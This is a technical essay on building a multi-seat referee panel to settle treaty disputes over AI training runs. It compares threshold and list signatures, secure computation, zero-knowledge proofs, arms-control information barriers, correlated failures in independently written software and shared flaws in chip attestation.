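Bacho, Das and colleagues point out in *Glacius* that most security proofs for threshold Schnorr signatures assume a static attacker, who chooses which members to corrupt before the protocol starts. A government trying to influence a panel would more likely watch the case first and then decide whom to approach. No such attack on FROST is known, but the parties to a treaty that adopted it would want a proof that covers this kind of attacker.

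### What happens when a seat drops out

With a list of ordinary signatures, the ruling is complete as soon as any three have arrived, in any order. FROST is more fragile because every part of the signature depends on the list of participants from the first round. If seats A, B and D begin and D then stops responding, the parts from A and B are useless, and C can't simply take D's place.

Seats that voted for the other party shouldn't be in the signing session, so the panel should vote first and sign afterwards. But a seat can vote with the majority and then hold up the signing. If it sends a wrong signature share, the others can identify it by checking the share against its public values. It could also send nothing and say that its lawyers are still reading the text. RFC 9591 leaves it to the panel to notice such silence and respond.

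Trying every possible group of signers in parallel would guarantee success, but a 7-of-13 council has 1,716 groups of seven. ROAST, a procedure that runs on top of FROST, needs at most n − k + 1 attempts, which is seven for the council and three for a 3-of-5 panel. The coordinator keeps a list of seats that are free to sign, starts a session whenever the list has k seats, and puts a seat back on the list only after that seat has completed its part in its current session.

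For example, suppose seats A, B and C are honest, while D and E have promised to sign but intend to stall. The coordinator starts a session with A, B and D. A and B send their parts and go back on the list, but D sends nothing. The next session has A, C and E, and E stalls. A and C go back on the list, and the third session, with A, B and C, produces a signature. Each staller can spoil only one session, because a seat doesn't go back on the list until it sends its part.

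Nobody has to set a time limit for replies, which helps when a late message might be the fault of the network or of a slow ministry. In tests by Ruffing, Ronge and colleagues (2022) with 100 signers and a quorum of 67, the honest signers finished within a few seconds even though the other 33 tried to block them. They also show that the method works with other threshold schemes, provided that these have one preparatory round and one signing round, can identify a cheating signer, and stay secure when sessions overlap.

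ROAST doesn't help if fewer than k seats are willing to sign. It also stalls if its coordinator stops, though several seats could each run a coordinator.

### Refreshing shares and replacing seats

A treaty might use the same key for decades, giving a spy time to steal three shares one after another. *Proactive secret sharing*, by Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, describes how to renew the shares periodically without changing the secret. The seats jointly generate a random line through the origin and add it to the old one. Working modulo 11, adding 4x to 7 + 3x gives 7 + 7x, so the shares change from 10, 2 and 5 to 3, 10 and 6, while the secret is still 7. A thief who combined seat 1's old share with seat 3's new one would compute 7 × 10 + 5 × 6 = 100, which reduces to 1 instead of 7.

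The seats can hand the key to a different panel in a similar way. Each of k old members treats its share as a secret and splits it among the new members, who combine the pieces using the usual weights. The new panel can have a different size and quorum, while the public key stays the same. The new members must check the pieces against the old panel's public values, because a dishonest old member could split a made-up number instead of its share.

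All of this depends on the old members deleting their old shares. Suppose a state leaves a 3-of-5 panel on bad terms and keeps its share. If two other members have also kept theirs, the three can keep signing rulings under the same public key, and no one checking the signatures will notice. Raising the quorum from three to four has the same weakness. The new quorum is binding only if at least three of the original five shares are deleted, and a state can't easily prove that it has kept no copy.

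It is therefore safer to generate a new key when members leave in anger. The difficulty is then getting the new key to everyone who checks rulings. A treaty body can update its records in an afternoon, but a chip has to receive the key in a form it can authenticate. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an update to their proposed devices could change the rules for accepting later updates, which would let the old approvers authorize a new panel key. A chip that never got the update would keep accepting rulings from the old panel.

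With a list of ordinary signatures, the treaty body would only need to replace the departing state's public key with another, and the departed state could keep its private key. Checkers would still need the new list, so updating chips would be no easier than with a new threshold key.

A list of signatures also works better than a threshold signature when different verdicts need different quorums. A threshold key has the same quorum for every message, so a panel that needed five votes to condemn and three to clear would have to run two keys. Every seat would have to hold a share of each key, and every checker would have to know which key belonged to which verdict. With a list, a checker only has to count the signatures.

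### What a valid signature proves

A threshold signature on the verdict "claimant" proves that someone used at least k key shares to sign it, but not that anyone ran operator 2,731. Three members can produce a valid signature on a false ruling if they are bribed, or if they skip the computation and let their machines sign whatever the coordinator sends. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check each message so that they don't become "signing oracles for arbitrary messages". On a panel, each seat's signing machine should sign a verdict only if it matches the one that seat has just computed.

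A stricter version would lock each share inside a device that releases its part of the signature only after running the agreed program. The signature would then be evidence that k devices had run the program, though it would be no more reliable than the devices. This design combines threshold signatures with the attestation schemes described earlier, and nobody seems to have built it for this purpose.

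If the signed message also contained the recomputed hash, anyone allowed to see the inputs could show that a ruling was false, but they might not be able to identify the members who signed it. A FROST signature is indistinguishable from an ordinary signature by one signer, so it doesn't reveal which members took part. If three members of a 3-of-5 panel signed a false ruling, outsiders couldn't tell from the signature which three were responsible, and the two honest members couldn't use it to clear themselves.

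### Finding out who signed

Boneh and Komlo distinguish private threshold signatures, which hide the signers, from accountable ones, which reveal all of them. In an accountable scheme, a dishonest quorum can't make its signature look like other members' work. Banks need this, for example, when three of five executives approve a transfer that turns out to be fraudulent. The list of ordinary signatures is the simplest accountable scheme. Others provide the same information in much less space. *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures*, by Boneh, Partap and Rotem, presents the first such schemes in which members can refresh their shares without changing the public key.

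States might have good reasons to keep the signers secret, though. A small country that rules against a powerful one may face retaliation. Boneh and Komlo propose a compromise in which the public learns neither the signers nor the quorum, but whoever holds a tracing key can identify the signers from the signature itself. They explain that a record kept by the coordinator isn't enough, because a dishonest quorum could work with the coordinator to leave its signature out or delete the entry later.

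The panel then has to decide who holds the tracing key. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability*, object that the original scheme relies on an honest tracer and an honest coordinator, and they distribute both roles. Boneh and Komlo also mention splitting the tracing key among several parties. If the panel members hold the shares, two shares must be enough to trace, because a false ruling by three of five members leaves only two honest ones. But any two members could then unmask the signers of an honest ruling and tell the state that lost. Giving the shares to outsiders would avoid this, but the states would have to agree on who they are.

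Private accountability also takes more space. The simpler of Boneh and Komlo's two efficient schemes uses 3n + 9 numbers per signature for a panel of n. At 32 bytes per number, a signature for a panel of five takes 768 bytes, four times as much as three ordinary signatures.

### Why a small panel may prefer a list

For five states that report to a treaty body, a plain list of signatures seems better in most respects. It identifies the signers, it needs no joint key generation, and a member that drops out can't interrupt the others. Members can sign different statements, so each can include the hash that its own machine computed, and dissenters can sign theirs too. A threshold signature can't record dissent. The list adds a few hundred bytes to the ruling. A state named on a false ruling might claim that somebody stole its key, but it would have to explain that in public.

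A threshold signature is more attractive when the chip checking the ruling has room for only one key, when the panel is large, or when its membership changes often and on friendly terms. A panel could also produce both a list of individual signatures for the treaty body and a threshold signature for chips. The chips would still accept a threshold signature from a quorum that had never submitted a list, so the treaty should count any such signature as a breach.

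The choice also depends on how mature the technology is. RFC 9591 is an informational document, not a standard. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is still collecting proposals under its formal call, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, January 2026). Teams had to present a preview before they could submit a full package of a specification, open-source code, test results and notes on patents. The three rounds of previews ended on 13 October and brought in 60 write-ups, including one for FROST. NIST said it would confirm the package deadlines only after the third round. Its list of publications still describes its 2022 notes on threshold Schnorr signatures as a draft.

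FROST also gives no protection against quantum computers, which could solve the discrete logarithm problem. That matters for a key built into chips that will be in use for years. At least three of the teams in NIST's process propose threshold versions of ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to resist quantum attacks, and two of them report patents or pending patents that may apply. A panel that uses a list can adopt ordinary ML-DSA without waiting for a threshold version. ML-DSA signatures are 2.4 to 4.6 kilobytes each, so a ruling with three of them would still fit easily in an email.

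Some states may not want to rely on an American standard. Aarne and Petrie mention the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two earlier encryption standards. A threshold signature requires all the seats to use the same scheme, whereas a list of signatures lets each state choose its own algorithm. If one of these algorithms were weak, an attacker could forge that state's vote but would still need two more for a ruling.

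## Checking the disputed step without showing it to the referees

Before panel members can sign anything, they have to check operator 2,731, and for that they need its input tensors. These may contain weights or training data, so every added seat is another place from which the claimant's secrets can escape. If each seat leaks with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n seats leaks is

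1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each referee leaks in 2 per cent of disputes (q = 0.02), a panel of five leaks in 9.6 per cent and a panel of seven in 13.2 per cent. Over ten disputes, the panel of five has a 64 per cent chance of at least one leak. A higher quorum doesn't help, because one leak is enough to expose the disputed step.

The claimant has to hide the tensors only from the panel. The challenger already has them because it repeated the training (if the challenger is a sealed cluster, it holds them under guard). Both parties can therefore help the panel check numbers that its members never see.

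### Narrowing the dispute to a few numbers

The protection that takes the least work is to continue Verde's search inside the operator. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a language model made by Meta. One of the model's operators multiplies a 2,048 × 16,384 matrix of inputs by a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix of weights. At two bytes per number, the weights alone take 537 megabytes.

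Each entry of the output depends on only one row of inputs and one column of weights. If the parties identify the first entry on which they differ, the panel needs 32,768 numbers to check it, or about 66 kilobytes. The parties can then commit to the running total after each addition and search those totals for the first difference. Fourteen questions narrow the dispute to a single multiplication and addition, and the panel sees one input, one weight and one running total.

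For this to work, the parties must have hashed their tensors as Merkle trees from the start. A Merkle path includes the hash of the neighbouring item, and if that item is a single two-byte number, anyone can find it by hashing all 65,536 possible values. To prevent this, the parties could pad each item with bytes derived from a key that they share and the panel doesn't have. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) use similar padding in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*. They store a warhead's radiation signature as 12 numbers on a punched card and publish the card's hash, so they fill the rest of the card with arbitrary bytes to make guessing impossible.

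A claimant who can tolerate revealing one weight per dispute may need no further protection. Other claimants may object that the one input revealed could come from sensitive training data, or that a hostile challenger could expose many weights by starting thousands of disputes. Narrowing the dispute still helps them, because it leaves a smaller calculation to hide with the more elaborate methods.

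### Machines that show only a pass or a fail

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem since about 1990. A warhead's radiation can show an inspector that the warhead is genuine, but it also reveals secrets of the design. Researchers therefore developed information barriers, devices that measure and analyse the radiation but display only a pass or a fail. Kütt and Glaser (2019) explain in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that the host must be confident that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector must be confident that it contains no hidden switch that fakes the result. Specialists call the host's check "certification" and the inspector's check "authentication".

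Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States built one of the earliest barriers, CIVET, around a circuit board designed for easy inspection. In *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements*, Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues (2001) report that CIVET had no operating system and kept all its software and data on four removable cards. The host and the inspector would each compile the program, then compare the two versions byte by byte. The inspector also supplied a card of check codes, and the processor stopped if any word of the program failed to match. To check the chips, the parties would choose some at random from a large batch and take them apart.

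The study's Russian co-authors liked the simple hardware but worried about the commercial compilers and software libraries, for which they had no description. They also considered how someone might cheat by disguising a memory chip as a capacitor or hiding a radioactive label on the warhead to trigger a false result. Certain digits in a tensor could trigger a rigged executor in much the same way as the label.

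Sandia National Laboratories' TRIS compares a warhead's radiation with a stored template. *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes a welded steel case containing two computers with a steel plate between them. The "red" computer handles the secret measurements and the "black" one communicates with the operator. During a measurement, they exchange only numbered message codes, sent as light through pinholes in the plate, so no single failure can release the secret data.

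Seager and colleagues considered secrecy the more important requirement and concluded that the host had to supply the equipment. But a host who owns the weapon, builds the device and controls the room can design "a machine that always gives you a green light", as Alexander Glaser says in Princeton University's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019). To guard against this, TRIS let the inspector type in a key, hashed its own software with that key, and displayed the result for comparison with a trusted copy. However, *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Merkle, Weber and colleagues, 2010) reports that one chip in the original design held data that this check didn't cover. Reading out the equivalent chip in the new version was one of the hardest parts of the project.

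Glaser and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody had yet successfully authenticated an information barrier. The United States once certified one for use on a classified object with Russian visitors present, but the visitors had no way to authenticate it. Sandia is still working on the problem, and Hamel, Hammon and colleagues (2024), in *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*, keep the division between red and black computers.

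A panel on AI training has an easier task. The claimant can't swap the input data under inspection, because both parties have committed to them. Data are also easy to copy, so each party can run the check on its own machine, as in Cankaya's auditing room, and nobody has to authenticate a rival's device.

Narrowing would even let the panel use very primitive hardware. Kütt and Glaser built their prototype around the 6502, a 1970s processor with about 4,200 transistors. They argue that its makers are unlikely to have planned a backdoor for warhead inspections decades later. If such a chip took four milliseconds for each multiplication and addition, the Llama matrix product would take 70 years, but a single entry would take about a minute, plus time for hashing.

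### Computing on shares

In secure multi-party computation, the claimant splits every number into random-looking parts and the seats calculate with those parts, so no seat ever holds the inputs.

Suppose a panel of three has to multiply a small weight matrix W, with rows (2, 3) and (1, 4), by a column of inputs x = (4, 2). A larger matrix product consists of many such columns. The answer is (14, 12), which leaves (3, 1) modulo 11. The claimant chooses two parts of W and x at random, and sets the third so that the sums come out right:

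| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Sum modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W, first row | (7, 1) | (3, 10) | (3, 3) | (2, 3) |
| W, second row | (5, 9) | (8, 2) | (10, 4) | (1, 4) |
| x | (6, 1) | (2, 7) | (7, 5) | (4, 2) |

Seat A gets parts 1 and 2, seat B gets parts 2 and 3, and seat C gets parts 3 and 1. Each seat lacks one random part, so it learns nothing about W or x. Multiplying out (W₁ + W₂ + W₃)(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) gives nine products, and for each of them some seat holds both factors:

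- seat A computes W₁x₁ + W₁x₂ + W₂x₁ = (4, 8)
- seat B computes W₂x₂ + W₂x₃ + W₃x₂ = (9, 1)
- seat C computes W₃x₃ + W₃x₁ + W₁x₃ = (1, 3)

These add up to (14, 12), which again leaves (3, 1). The seats don't have to reveal even this total, because they can subtract the claimed output from it while it is still in parts and reveal only whether the difference is zero.

The seats also need to know that the claimant has split the right tensors into shares. Since the challenger has the same tensors, both parties can generate the shares from one agreed random seed, and each seat can compare the two deliveries. The panel would need the much slower method of computing the tensors' hashes on shares only if the deliveries differed.

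Real operators take longer than this example because the seats must also reproduce floating-point rounding, which means exchanging messages at every addition. If each addition took ten exchanges of a tenth of a second each, the 16,384 additions needed for one entry of the Llama product would take about four and a half hours, which is acceptable for a treaty dispute.

In the example, any two seats can pool their parts and read everything, so the claimant needs an honest majority. A panel of five can use Shamir shares, which any three seats can combine to recover the inputs. At the leak rate of 2 per cent, the chance that at least three seats leak their shares is 0.008 per cent. If every seat saw the tensors, the chance of a leak would be 9.6 per cent. As long as messages arrive on time, existing protocols let three honest seats finish the computation even if the other two lie or quit.

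A claimant that distrusts most of the panel can demand a protocol that keeps the inputs secret even if four of the five members conspire. But that computation needs all five members, so any one of them can abort it. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that without an honest majority, no protocol can guarantee in general that either everyone learns the result or nobody does. A member could see that its ally was about to lose and quit before the others learned the result. Some protocols identify the member that quit, but the panel still has no ruling.

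Neither version gives outsiders any evidence. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) classes multi-party computation as a tool for confidentiality, not verification. If the holders of three of the five seats in the honest-majority version conspire, they can report any result they like.

### Proving a single operator

A zero-knowledge proof does give outsiders evidence. The prover rewrites a calculation as a long list of equations, called constraints, and convinces the verifier that it knows numbers that satisfy them all, without revealing the numbers. In the dispute, a party would prove that operator 2,731, applied to the inputs behind the agreed hashes, gives an output with the hash that party stated. Both parties have the inputs, so either may try, but only a party whose output is correct can succeed.

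Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, according to Xia and colleagues, but producing one takes much longer. One system they survey takes almost 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters processed 2,048 tokens correctly. Another takes two to four minutes to prove one step of fine-tuning, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. A newer system from the company Attestable reaches 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single GPU.

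Such systems generally convert the model to whole numbers first, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. A panel comparing exact hashes can't use such a proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design that includes the floating-point rounding, at an estimated 90 constraints per multiplication and addition. They assume that one GPU can prove a million constraints per second and costs $2 an hour. The first two rows of the table give their estimates for Llama 3.1 405B, and the last two follow from their assumptions.

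| What the party proves | Constraints | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4,605 random entries of one matrix product | 20 billion | 20 seconds on 1,024 GPUs, $12 |
| Random entries from every layer of one training step | 26 trillion | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, $14,000 |
| Every entry of one matrix product | 50 trillion | 14 hours on 1,024 GPUs, $28,000 |
| One chosen entry of one matrix product | 51 million | Under a minute on one GPU, about 3 cents |

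Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think current proof systems cannot prove every entry of the matrix product, so they rely on random samples. If at least 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, 4,605 samples will almost certainly include one of them. But the product has 33.5 million entries, and if only one is wrong, the chance of sampling it is about 1 in 7,300.

In a refereed dispute, an honest challenger knows which entry is wrong, so one exact proof is enough. The proof needs about 1.5 million constraints for the arithmetic and at most 49 million to show that all 32,768 inputs match their commitments.

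Proving only the disputed step is far cheaper than proving the whole run. At $14,000 per step, even sampled proofs for 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the $100 million that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume for the training itself. A proof of the whole run must also account for every intermediate value, whereas in a dispute both parties have already accepted everything before operator 2,731.

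All these figures for exact floating-point proofs are estimates. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years. They also say nobody has yet produced a proof in native floating-point arithmetic for the backward half of a full language model's training, which works out how to adjust the weights. A dispute over one entry requires proving much less, because a matrix product in the backward half consists of the same multiplications and additions as any other.

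But the parties would have to prepare for such proofs before training. SHA-256 takes about 7,500 constraints for each block of data it hashes, while Poseidon, a hash function designed for these proofs, takes about 75. A claimant that had committed to its tensors with SHA-256 would therefore need much more computation to produce the proof.

### Sharing the verifier's role

A proof can take less computation if it has to convince only the panel, because the prover avoids much of the heavy cryptography that a public proof needs. In a multi-verifier proof, the prover gives the seats shares of the inputs, the output and every intermediate value. The seats only check that these values are consistent, whereas in multi-party computation they would perform the calculation themselves.

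To check a multiplication w × x = y, for example, the prover also shares a decoy, made of two random numbers a and b and their product c. Once all the shares have arrived, the seats draw a random number e and combine the real multiplication with the decoy so that the result is

e × (error in y) − (error in c)

They reveal only this result and some masked values. An honest prover always gets zero, while a cheating prover gets zero only if its error in c happens to suit e, which has a 1 in 11 chance in arithmetic modulo 11. Real schemes use numbers so large that this chance is negligible.

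A corrupt seat can help a cheating prover in two ways. If it knows e beforehand, it can tell the prover which error to put in c, so every seat should contribute to the random draw. It can also lie about its share of the result. If the seats use additive shares, which add up to the hidden number, one accomplice is enough. Suppose the result is 4. The prover knows all the shares, so it can tell its accomplice to report a share that is 4 lower, and the false proof passes.

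Shamir shares offer more protection. Let any t shares reveal nothing and any t + 1 determine the number. If at least t + 1 of the n seats are honest, their shares fix the true result, and a false share will be inconsistent with them. Then t conspiring seats can't learn the secrets, and a prover with n − t − 1 accomplices can't pass off a false result. The two limits add up to n − 1, as do the numbers of corrupt and silent seats that a quorum can tolerate. A panel of five can withstand two conspirators of each kind if t = 2, while t = 3 protects the secrets from three seats but the result from only one.

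A corrupt seat can also sabotage an honest party's proof by sending a false share. With five seats and t = 2, the others can detect up to two false shares but reliably correct only one. Because the proof convinces only the seats that hold shares, outsiders still have to trust the panel's vote.

### Leaks through deliberate faults

A seat's machine can leak the inputs through its behaviour wherever it reads them, as it does behind an information barrier. In Cankaya's auditing room, a machine can send its owner a 0 by answering correctly and a 1 by giving a wrong answer that blocks the message. The agreed limit on failures, or fault budget, exists because of this leak, which Cankaya traces to earlier work by Yen and Joye. The limit can't be zero, because honest machines fail too.

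Such a budget limits the leak less than it seems to, because the choice of which audits to spoil also carries information. A machine that is allowed to fail up to 10 of 1,000 audits can choose among about 2.7 × 10²³ patterns, enough to send about 78 bits. If it is allowed only two failures, it can still send about 19 bits. Those could answer 19 yes-or-no questions about the training data, and over seven periods of 1,000 audits the machine could send a 128-bit encryption key.

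The budget can be this small because chips rarely make silent errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. If three machines spent an hour each on every one of 1,000 audits, they would make at most 0.3 silent errors in total on average, and the chance of more than two would be below 0.4 per cent. Software bugs and operating mistakes would cause more errors, so the parties would need a trial period before setting the budget. Cankaya leaves open what level of leakage is acceptable.

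With a quorum of 3 of 5, a single dissenter can't block the ruling, so a dissenter can't send a signal if only the ruling leaves the room. Naming the members who signed breaks that condition. If the panel publishes every seat's verdict, each seat can send up to 1.6 bits per dispute by choosing among "claimant", "challenger" and "neither". Signatures can hide more, because many schemes let the signer choose a random number. The machines that read the tensors should therefore send out only their verdicts, and devices outside the room, which have never held the tensors, should sign them.

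A compromised challenger in a sealed cluster could leak much more. It can choose where the two computations first differ by making a deliberate mistake there, and the panel learns the location. A run of 10,000 steps, with 4,096 operators per step and 550 billion multiplications in each operator, has about 2 × 10¹⁹ possible locations, so each false dispute could leak about 64 bits. The treaty would need to limit how many disputes such a challenger may lose.

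### When anyone can check the proof

Referees who check only a zero-knowledge proof see no secrets they could leak, so adding more of them doesn't increase the claimant's risk. If the proof is public, the panel doesn't need to recompute the operator. Anyone can then catch a false ruling on the arithmetic, as they could with the published steps of OPEN-1B, but without seeing the inputs.

This holds only if everyone accepts the proof system. Some systems start from a secret that their creators must destroy, because anyone who kept it could forge proofs. Cankaya mentions types that need no such secret but produce larger proofs. The states would also have to agree on the verifier program and on an exact description of the operator, including its rounding rules, because even a valid proof is useless if it is for the wrong operator.

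The panel would keep its other duties, such as dating the parties' messages and ruling on the structure of the graph. It would also have to decide what happens if neither party delivers a valid proof by the deadline. Both outputs may be wrong, or an honest party's proving hardware may have broken down, and the panel couldn't tell which from the lack of a proof.

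## Collusion, loyal voting and shared faults

The earlier voting odds assumed that panel members err independently. But they can easily be wrong together if they buy chips with the same flaw, install software with the same bug, or answer to governments that want the same outcome. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single fault or pressure makes several parts of a system fail at once.

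### How a shared cause changes the odds

Suppose, as before, that each seat has a 10 per cent chance of voting for the wrong party for reasons of its own. Now add a 2 per cent chance of something that makes every seat vote for the wrong party, such as a bug in a library they all use. When that happens, the ruling is wrong whatever the quorum. The other 98 per cent of the time, the earlier odds apply. For a 2-of-3 panel, the chance of a wrong ruling is

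0.02 + 0.98 × 0.028 = 0.047

| Panel | Wrong ruling, independent errors only | Wrong ruling, with a 2% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| One referee | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 2.8% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.27% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% |

With independent errors, a majority panel of seven is wrong about a tenth as often as a panel of three. With the common cause, it is wrong about half as often, and no panel of any size has an error rate below 2 per cent. Halving the chance of the common cause to 1 per cent would cut the 3-of-5 panel's error rate to 1.8 per cent, which is lower than adding seats could achieve.

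The 2 per cent figure is illustrative. The calculation also assumes that the shared fault favours the cheat, which a random bug seldom would. If all the seats have a bug that the parties' machines don't, the seats will produce identical hashes that probably match neither party's, and the panel will unanimously rule for "neither". If the claimant's machines have the same bug, the panel will uphold the claimant against an honest challenger who followed the specification.

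### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

Software engineers once hoped to make programs reliable with a method much like a panel's. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the majority answer counts. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether programs written separately also fail independently.

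Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all from the same specification for an anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program so that a common test wouldn't filter out common faults. The 27 programs then ran on a million random inputs. For each input, Knight and Leveson compared each program's 241 yes-or-no results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

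Each program was very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight failed at once. If the failures had been independent, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post that revisits the data. Similar teaching at one university doesn't explain the overlap, because all the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

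About half of the faults affected more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that different people make the same mistakes on the harder parts of a problem, and didn't blame the specification. The cosine mistake is worrying for the referee's work, since a panel's programmers have to get rounding exactly right.

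Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the experiment for years. They called it a casual classroom exercise with a small problem and too little testing, and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Their own study had six versions in six languages, and only one pair among the 82 faults found before acceptance was identical.

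In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They said the six-language study had counted identical faults but never tested whether failures coincided, even though different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They added that the study's 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. This is one side's account, but it cites a NASA-led analysis of 20 programs from four universities that also rejected the assumption of independent failures, and one of the critics had taken part in that analysis.

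Neither experiment showed that voting is useless. In Knight and Leveson's, voting helped a great deal, though far less than the usual calculation would have predicted. A single program failed on average about 700 times per million inputs, and a group of three voting by majority failed about 40 times. The usual calculation assumes that programs fail independently and, applied to the individual programs' failure counts, gives about 1 failure per million.

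### Versions written by AI

Governments today might well have AI write their referee software. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the acceptance test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Majority voting among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and more than two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed.

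Ron and colleagues traced most of the shared errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had ruled out the specification as a cause. Using several programming languages does little to prevent shared errors. Shape of Code counts between 424 and 426 coincident failures within each of the three languages.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Groups of five versions achieved 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and groups from a single model achieved less than 30 per cent. The choice of models mattered much more than the language or the prompt. Five states that asked the same model to write their software would therefore get less protection than they would from five programs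 that failed independently.

A matrix multiplication is much simpler than an anti-missile system, and panel members can compare their programs on billions of inputs before any dispute. But a claimant that knows about a bug can try to steer the dispute towards an input it affects, even if the bug affects only 40 inputs in a million and would hardly ever matter by accident. Cankaya points out that attackers can also test their methods in secret on replicas of the verification equipment.

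### Flaws in attestation from several chip makers

A panel of chips from several makers relies on the chips not sharing a weakness, but recent disclosures show that they sometimes do. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack on the protected areas of both Intel's and AMD's server processors. The attack required physical access but only cheap equipment. SC Media reported that it could also yield attestation keys that compromise the equivalent protection on Nvidia's AI chips, so one attack affected three makers.

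In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirmed that the work covered several generations of its server processors, including the Xeon 6, and repeated that its protection did not cover such physical attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD took the same position and said that it planned no fix. The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

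More disclosures followed in 2026:

- In July, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covered a weakness in a protocol for connecting to attested machines. It affected products from Meta and Edgeless Systems, and a standards group is adding formal verification to its work.
- In August, Intel (2026) released an update for a high-severity flaw in some Xeon 6 processors.
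- In September, The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) described another attack that worked against both companies' products.
- In November, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) described two attacks on AMD's technology, one of which allowed forged attestation reports.

Vendors sometimes offer updates for flaws they consider outside their threat models. AMD did so in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* for a flaw that required physical access.

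The vendors exclude physical attacks, which is defensible for ordinary cloud customers because a provider that tampered with its own servers would risk its whole business. But a referee's chips have to sit in some country, whose government may want a particular ruling, so physical attacks are what the parties to a treaty should worry about most. The panel would have to guard the chips physically, as Cankaya assumes for all verification equipment, and trust in its rulings would then depend as much on the guards as on the signatures.

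Forged reports also weaken the main advantage of attestations over governments' votes. A party that has lost unfairly can still publish the signed statements, but they are good evidence only if nobody has obtained the signing keys. If two of three makers' chips have the same flaw, one attacker can cast two of the three votes. Once the flaw is disclosed, earlier rulings also become doubtful, because nobody can be sure who else knew about it.

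### Counting the supply chains

Chips from an American, a European and a Chinese brand would be fully independent only if the brands also had separate circuit designs, design software, factories, production machines and memory suppliers. AMD and Nvidia compete, but both have the Taiwanese company TSMC make their most advanced chips. TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that print the finest circuits.

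*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats this concentration as an opportunity, because a treaty can impose rules on nearly all advanced chips while there are few manufacturers. The paper warns that this opportunity is disappearing. A divided referee needs separate suppliers, because a shared one could cause several seats to fail together. The paper also mentions proposals to build security processors from open-source designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. Every state could then inspect the design, but a bug that they all missed would be in every seat's processor.

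Inspection doesn't solve the problem either. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, who conclude that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. A flaw can enter through a circuit block bought from another company or a part swapped during packaging, and no update can remove it once the chip is in use. Even researchers studying diverse hardware have trouble obtaining it. Cankaya describes SAFER PATH, a system meant to tolerate sabotaged processors by using physically different ones, but its prototype had 30 identical cores on one chip.

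A simple calculation shows why suppliers matter more than flags. Suppose that each maker has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, and that all of a corrupt maker's chips vote for the cheat. On a 3-of-5 panel:

- With five makers, the chance of a wrong ruling is 0.86 per cent.
- With three makers that supply two, two and one of the seats, any two corrupt makers control a majority. The chance is 2.8 per cent, the same as for a panel of three.
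- With one maker that supplies three of the seats, the chance is 10 per cent, the same as for a single referee.

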